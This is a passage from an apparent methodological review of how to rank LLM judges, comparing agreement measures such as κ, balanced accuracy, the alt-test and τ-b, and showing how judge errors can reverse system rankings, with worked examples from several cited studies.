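Correcting for chance greatly lowers the constant judge's score, but Judge R overtakes it only with squared distances, which make answering 4 instead of 5 a much smaller error than answering 5 instead of 2. A researcher who ranks judges by mixed-panel agreement therefore still has to choose a distance, and that choice can reverse the ranking.

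Omar and colleagues don't compare the ranking by mixed-panel agreement with the ranking by ρ anywhere in the paper or its appendices. Their closest comparison is an appendix table of the alt-test's winning rate, ω, for 94 combinations of judge and dataset. AltRA-Test and the alt-test gave the same verdict in 68 of them. AltRA-Test accepted the judge in 44 combinations and the alt-test in 42, but these were often different combinations.

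That table allows a rough comparison of rankings on the two datasets where the same people labelled every item and ω varied enough to be useful. With each judge's best prompt, the τ-b between mixed-panel agreement and ω over 11 judges is 0.67 on DICES-350 and 0.42 on SummEval. On SummEval, Qwen3-8B beat all three experts and GPT-5.6 Terra beat only one, but mixed-panel agreement is lower for Qwen3-8B (0.51) than for GPT-5.6 Terra (0.56). Label imbalance could explain this if Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, gave more of the high ratings that experts usually gave. But ω is very coarse with three experts, so the SummEval τ-b is weak evidence of how ρ would have ranked these judges.

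Mixed-panel agreement scores can also be too close together to rank judges with confidence, because only one label in three comes from the judge. On CEBaB, 11 models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to Gemini-3.1 Pro all scored between 0.77 and 0.79 with step-by-step prompts. Differences that small are worth acting on only if the confidence intervals are narrow.

### Graded student answers

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, applied the alt-test and a measure of human agreement to 631 exam-style answers written in German by students of economics and medicine. Between two and five trained raters graded the answers on criteria such as whether an argument was coherent or a diagnosis correct, but not every rater graded every answer. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with many prompts, on 103 criteria across eight tasks.

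Baumartz and colleagues use an agreement measure that resembles AltRA-Test's but replaces all of one rater's grades with the model's. They check whether Krippendorff's α falls, and repeat this for every rater. For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one rater without lowering α. In the alt-test, with an ε of 0.15, at least one combination passed on 90 criteria. They conclude from both results that models can take a rater's place on most criteria.

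They acknowledge that these are best cases. Most criteria had about 50 combinations of model and prompt and at least three raters to replace, so a single success among 150 or more attempts was enough. Replacing an unusual rater can also raise agreement even if the model isn't especially good. The raters had an α of only 0.04 on whether answers to one economics task reached a clear conclusion, apparently because one of them graded differently from the others. The best replacement raised it to 0.47. AltRA-Test reduces this problem by replacing a random person's label on each item.

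The two measures differed much more on how often models succeeded. Of the 5,787 combinations of model, prompt and criterion, 2,423 (42%) passed the alt-test, but only 15% of the replacements left α at least as high as before. Part of the gap arises because the alt-test had an allowance of 0.15 and the agreement measure had none.

The two measures also gave different rankings. Baumartz and colleagues ranked combinations of model and prompt by the number of criteria on which they passed the alt-test, not by ρ. The same combination came first by both measures on three of the eight tasks, far more often than chance would produce with about 50 candidates. But the two top tens overlapped by only 21% on average over seven tasks, and not at all on the eighth. If 21% is the share of the ten places that the lists had in common, it is about what chance would give, since two random selections of ten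 from 50 would overlap by 20% on average.

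## Ranking judges by kappa, balanced accuracy and the system rankings they produce

Most of the comparisons between ρ and conventional measures involved only four to six judges. Two larger studies compared 21 judges (210 pairs) and 54 judges (1,431 pairs). Neither reports ρ, but both show how much the ranking of judges depends on which of the other measures is used.

### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

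In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models choose the better of two answers on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled with people's preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. For each judge they report raw agreement (the share of verdicts that match the human label) and Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance. The last two columns compare the order of judges by raw agreement with their order by κ, and come from applying the τ-b formula to the published scores.

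| Benchmark | Mean raw agreement | Mean κ | Mean gap in points | Reversed pairs (of 210) | τ-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 0.44 | 38.6 | 25 | 0.75 |
| JudgeBench | 0.79 | 0.55 | 23.7 | 7 | 0.93 |
| RewardBench | 0.91 | 0.81 | 10.2 | 6 | 0.94 |

κ is far below raw agreement for every judge, and Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement badly overstates how well models judge. That is a change of level, which need not change the order. With Pₒ for raw agreement and Pₑ for chance agreement, as before, the definition of κ gives

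gap = Pₒ − κ = (1 − Pₒ) × Pₑ / (1 − Pₑ)

If Pₑ is the same for every judge, a judge with higher raw agreement always has a higher κ. The two measures can rank judges differently only if the judges use the labels in different proportions, or if the measures are computed on different items.

With two equally common labels, Pₑ is 0.5 and the gap is 1 − Pₒ. This predicts average gaps of 21 points on JudgeBench and 9 on RewardBench, close to the actual ones. The formula suggests that the gap is smaller on RewardBench because the judges were right more often there. This is a simpler explanation than the one Norman and colleagues give, which is that RewardBench has a different label distribution.

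MT-Bench doesn't fit the formula. With three labels and the Pₑ of about 1/3 that Norman and colleagues assume, a raw agreement of 0.83 should be about 8 points above κ, but the gap is 38.6 points. This is partly because raw agreement follows a common convention and leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while κ includes them. At the same Pₑ, a mean κ of 0.44 implies that the judges agreed with people on only about 63% of all the comparisons, so leaving out the ties accounts for about half of the gap and chance for the rest.

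The ties may also explain why MT-Bench has the most reversed pairs. A judge that never answers "tie" loses no raw agreement when people answer "tie", but its κ is lower. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, is sixth by raw agreement and 13th by κ. The two judges in each of the 25 reversed pairs differ by at most 0.014 in raw agreement, so judges that are far apart keep their order.

On two benchmarks, the top judge depends on whether judges are ranked by raw agreement or κ. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest raw agreement and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest κ. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 in raw agreement by about three items out of 350 but has a lower κ. Either judge would be a reasonable choice in both cases.

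Changing the benchmark matters much more. The τ-b between the order by κ on MT-Bench and the order by κ on JudgeBench is only 0.36. Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth to 20th and GPT-4o from eighth to 18th, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to fifth. Part of this is noise, because the 21 values of κ on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. The labels also differ, since MT-Bench records which answer people preferred and JudgeBench records which answer is correct. A model can share people's preferences without being able to tell which solution to a maths problem is correct, so changing the agreement measure won't fix a ranking based on the wrong kind of label.

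### Correlation and kappa for 54 judges

*Judge's Verdict* compares correlation with κ on a task that depends less on personal taste. Three experts and 54 language models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving 0 for a failure, 0.5 for a partial answer and 1 for a full one. According to the paper, a judge that always scored 0.3 too low could have a correlation of 0.95 but a κ of only 0.45.

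That judge is hypothetical, and none of the 54 real ones resembles it. The rankings by correlation and by κ have a τ-b of about 0.90, and fewer than 5% of judge pairs are in reversed order. Llama-3-70B is first by correlation and third by κ. Mixtral-8x22B is first by κ and trails Llama-3-70B in correlation by 0.001. The largest changes in rank are among small, weak models such as Nemotron-Nano-8B, which is 45th by correlation and tied for 37th by κ.

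The paper's own selection of good judges also hardly depends on κ. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, and 27 of those also passed a test for a κ close to or above the human level. A correlation threshold of 0.825 alone would have selected the same 27 models.

On SummEval, by contrast, the judges with the best correlations were often a point too strict. A reference answer and a three-step scale probably leave much less room for such a shift.

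### Balanced accuracy, for tasks with known answers

Some tasks have right answers that researchers can establish, at least for a test set. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider a judge that decides whether each response has some property, such as violating a safety policy. The aim is to compare how often different systems produce such responses. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone. Then

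balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

The argument for this measure starts from what the judge does to a system's violation rate. If the true rate is x, the judge will report

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The first part counts the violations it catches and the second its false alarms. If another system's true rate is higher by Δx, the reported rate is higher by

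Δy = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × Δx

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a measure from medical testing. It is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two rank judges in the same order. A judge with a J of 0.6 shrinks every difference between systems to 60% of its real size. A judge that never flags anything has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, even if its accuracy is above 0.9.

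One of their examples has 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. The κ values here are calculated from the published counts.

| | Judge S | Judge T |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 harmless responses | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| κ | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge T has higher accuracy than Judge S because most responses in the test set are harmless and Judge T raises fewer false alarms. Judge T also has a higher κ, so correcting for chance does not have the same effect as giving both classes equal weight. If half of the responses were violations and both judges kept their current error rates, κ would equal J and the order would reverse, with 0.61 for Judge S and 0.49 for Judge T. At fixed error rates, balanced accuracy is the same for any mix of responses.

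When the two classes in a yes/no task are equally common, accuracy, κ and balanced accuracy rank judges in the same order. This is one reason raw agreement and κ agreed so well on RewardBench, where the order of the two answers was random, so each position was right about half the time.

Collot and colleagues call Judge S the better choice, but J measures only how much of the true difference between two systems remains in a judge's results, not the random variation around it. Suppose one system violates the policy 5% of the time and another 15%, and the judge sees 1,000 responses from each. Judge S would report a difference of 6.1 points and Judge T 4.9. But Judge S's false alarms add noise, and the expected difference is about 3.4 standard errors for Judge S and 3.3 for Judge T, so they are almost equally good at showing which system is worse.

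In a second example from the paper, one judge catches 25% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, while the other catches 20% and raises no false alarms. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the first, at 0.61 against 0.60. But if two systems had true violation rates of 10% and 20%, with 1,000 responses each, the expected difference between their measured rates would be 2.1 standard errors under the first judge and 2.6 under the second. Choosing by balanced accuracy therefore gives the wrong judge here, unless the samples are so large that noise hardly matters.

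Balanced accuracy still did best in the paper's simulations, which covered 100,000 scenarios with three judges and five systems each. In 75% of scenarios, it selected the judge that ranked the systems best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for the F1 score. The simulations drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Researchers would rarely shortlist such judges, so the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller in practice.

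### Agreement measures when people's labels may be wrong

Collot and colleagues reject κ and similar measures because consistency with another rater is not the aim when the truth is known. But the truth isn't known for most of the tasks on which researchers would use ρ, and mistaken labels are especially harmful when a class is rare.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are real violations and the majority human label is wrong on 5% of each class. People will then label about 95 responses as violations, half of them harmless. If these labels are treated as the truth, a perfect judge would seem to miss half the violations, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.75.

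κ suffers too, falling to about 0.63 for the same perfect judge. Its advantage is that it requires no decision about whose labels are right. Exchanging the two raters leaves κ unchanged, whereas balanced accuracy changes if the judge's labels become the answer key. The same formula also gives the agreement between two people, which helps show whether a κ of 0.63 reflects a poor judge or unreliable labels.

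Balanced accuracy is better for comparing judges on JudgeBench or on a carefully checked set of safety violations. Agreement measures make fewer assumptions when the labels are themselves opinions, as with coherence ratings or emotive rhetoric.

### When a more accurate judge gives a worse system ranking

The case for balanced accuracy also assumes that a judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rate on every system. Many researchers use a judge only to rank systems, such as chatbots, and then how the errors are spread across systems can matter more than how many there are.

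Suppose two systems each give 100 answers, of which 70 are good for System 1 and 65 for System 2. Judge U mislabels a fifth of each system's good answers and a fifth of its bad ones. It labels 62 of System 1's answers good (70 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2) and 59 of System 2's, which shrinks the gap but keeps the order. Judge V makes only ten mistakes, all of them bad answers from System 2 that it labels good. It labels 70 of System 1's answers good and 75 of System 2's, so it ranks the systems wrongly even though it is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for Judge U.

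More answers from the same two systems would make Judge U's ranking more reliable, because its errors affect both systems in the same way, but they would not correct Judge V's ranking. Some strong biases cancel out if the test is well designed. Qwen 3 8B, one of the 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested, changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench comparisons when the two answers swapped places, although it was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated the same comparison. If every system's answers appear first half the time, no system benefits overall from a preference for one position.

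A judge that treats every system equally is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if there are two possible scores and the judge does better than guessing. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that the guarantee fails with three or more scores. Suppose answers deserve 0, 1 or 2 points and a judge gives 0 to every answer that deserves 1. A system that writes 100 answers worth 1 point has a true average of 1, and one that writes 45 answers worth 2 and 55 worth 0 has a true average of 0.9. The judge applies the same rule to both systems but gives them averages of 0 and 0.9, which reverses their order.

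### How well item-level scores predict system rankings

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 48 judges ranked 63 systems by their answers to 500 instructions. Eight judges were reward models, which are trained to score answers, and the other 40 were ten language models with four kinds of prompt each. The best judge's ranking had a τ of 0.83 with the Chatbot Arena ranking. The kind of prompt mattered nearly as much as the model. Asking for a score or a verbal grade generally worked better than asking the judge to compare each answer with a reference system's.

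Among the judges with RewardBench accuracy scores, those that judged single answers better did not always rank systems better. Gera and colleagues note that their prompts differed from RewardBench's and that some reward models may have been tuned to that benchmark, so the distribution of errors does not explain all of the difference. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, also found that accuracy on single comparisons did not always identify the best judge for ranking systems. Judges' agreement with people fell sharply when the systems were close in quality, even for judges that did very well on a wide range of systems.

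This limits what a high τ between system rankings can show. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same concern about search engines, saying it is unclear whether LLM judges can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems. A collection with several weak systems gives every judge many easy pairs, as the large differences between the six models did in the comparison of accuracy with ρ.

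Disagreement on single items can also have little effect on system rankings. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test collection for search, used relevance labels from people and from language models to rank 15 search systems. The language models often disagreed with the reference labels on individual documents, but when systems were ranked by the share of relevant results in their top ten, the models' rankings had a τ of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking. One human annotator's labels changed the ranking more, moving the third-best system to ninth.

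### Five judges and nine chatbots

Han and Kim's Chatbot Arena study provides both kinds of score for the same judges on the same answers. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results, though they later dropped a planned sixth judge. They expected low agreement with single votes but a median τ above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the users', and found a median of 0.67.

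The last column of the table shows how much higher Anthropic's systems scored with the judge than with the users, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Judge | κ with single votes | τ-b with the users' ranking | Reversed system pairs (of 36) | Advantage for Anthropic's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 2 | −0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 2 | −0.10 |
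| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 6 | +0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 6 | +0.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 15 | +0.25 |

The order of the judges by κ matches their order by τ apart from the two ties, so choosing the judge with the highest κ would have given one of the two best rankers. A random order of the five judges would match this well only 3% of the time. This is modest evidence for item-level scores, since there are only five judges and three come from one company. κ is also a poor guide to how much better one judge ranks systems than another. Haiku's κ is only 0.05 higher than Sonnet's, yet Sonnet reverses three times as many pairs of systems.

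The last column suggests why. The users ranked the three Claude systems last. Sonnet, Opus and Luna rated those systems more favorably than the users did, which moved the Claude systems up past others. For example, Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth instead of seventh. Haiku and Flash-Lite rated the Claude systems less favorably than the users did, by about as much as Opus rated them more favorably. This put the Claude systems further behind but changed few places, because they were already last.

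Haiku and Flash-Lite may be more consistent than voters. Gera and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in several judges, which preferred a strong system more than 90% of the time when people preferred it about 80% of the time. Exaggerating a difference between two systems doesn't change which one ranks higher. People had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems. For 22 of those pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to reliably identify the system people preferred, while eight of the pairs needed at least 50 human votes.

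Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, the other judges did not reliably reproduce the users' preference on all 23 pairs. Sonnet failed on six, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. Han and Kim caution that the users' votes measure preference, not correctness, so these results don't establish that Haiku is a better judge than Opus more generally.

### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge can completely reverse a ranking without deliberately favouring any system. This happens when the judge's answers are treated as correct in scoring systems that are better than the judge.

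Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. System 1 gets the same 84 right and four more, for a total of 88. System 2 gets the same 84 right and ten more, for a total of 94. If both systems are graded against the judge's answers, System 1 scores 96, because it gets credit for the 84 shared correct answers and for the 12 questions on which it makes the same mistake as the judge. System 2 shares only six mistakes and scores 90. Each question that a system gets right and the judge gets wrong lowers the system's score, so System 2 ranks below System 1 even though it is more accurate.

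Real systems don't improve so neatly, but Dorner and colleagues also show the effect in practice. They scored the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, against the answers of Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one but did not fully reverse it.

They also calculate the worst case for a given level of agreement. If a judge agrees with the true score on a share r of a system's answers, its average for that system can be too high or too low by up to 1 − r. One system's average may be too high by that much while another's is too low by the same amount, so the order is guaranteed only when their true averages differ by more than 2(1 − r). With 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. Guaranteeing the order of two systems two points apart would require agreement above 99%. Most judges will do better than the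 worst case, but the agreement rate alone can't show which ones.

A researcher can correct the bias with some true labels for each system:

corrected score = average judge score + average difference between true and judge scores

The first average uses many items, and the second uses only the labelled ones. Because the correction is separate for each system, it removes bias in favour of any of them. Human labels are still needed, however. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated system's own score, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

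### System rankings and ρ

ρ is an item-level score as well. Which system produced an item plays no part in the calculation, so ρ cannot distinguish errors that are spread evenly from errors that favour one system.

Average advantage probability gives judges so much credit on items that annotators disagree on that even a judge that reverses a ranking of systems can get a perfect score. In this example, three annotators decide whether each of 200 answers is good.

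| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three say good | 50 | 50 |
| Two say good, one says bad | 30 | 0 |
| Two say bad, one says good | 0 | 30 |
| All three say bad | 20 | 20 |
| Good answers by majority vote | 80 | 50 |
| Good answers according to the judge | 50 | 80 |

The judge agrees with every unanimous panel and sides with the lone dissenter on every contested answer. It never contradicts all three annotators, so its ρ is 1, even though it puts System 2 ahead by 30 answers and the majority puts System 1 ahead by 30. Its accuracy of 0.70 does indicate a problem. The example is extreme, but a judge that prefers one system would be most likely to favor it where people disagree.

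No study appears to have tested whether judges with a higher ρ produce better system rankings. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) come closest in *BenGER*. They evaluated 12 language models on German legal problems and ran the alt-test on human-graded solutions. They also compared six judges' system rankings with one another, but not with a human ranking. Only 15 of the 45 human-graded solutions came from language models, too few to rank 12 systems.

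SummEval would allow a direct test, because its experts rated summaries from all 16 summarisers. A researcher could rank the summarisers by the experts' average ratings and by each judge's, calculate τ between the two rankings for each judge, and check whether τ rises with ρ. There is reason to doubt that it would for consistency, because the constant judge would beat all six models on ρ but could not rank the summarisers, since it would give them all the same average.
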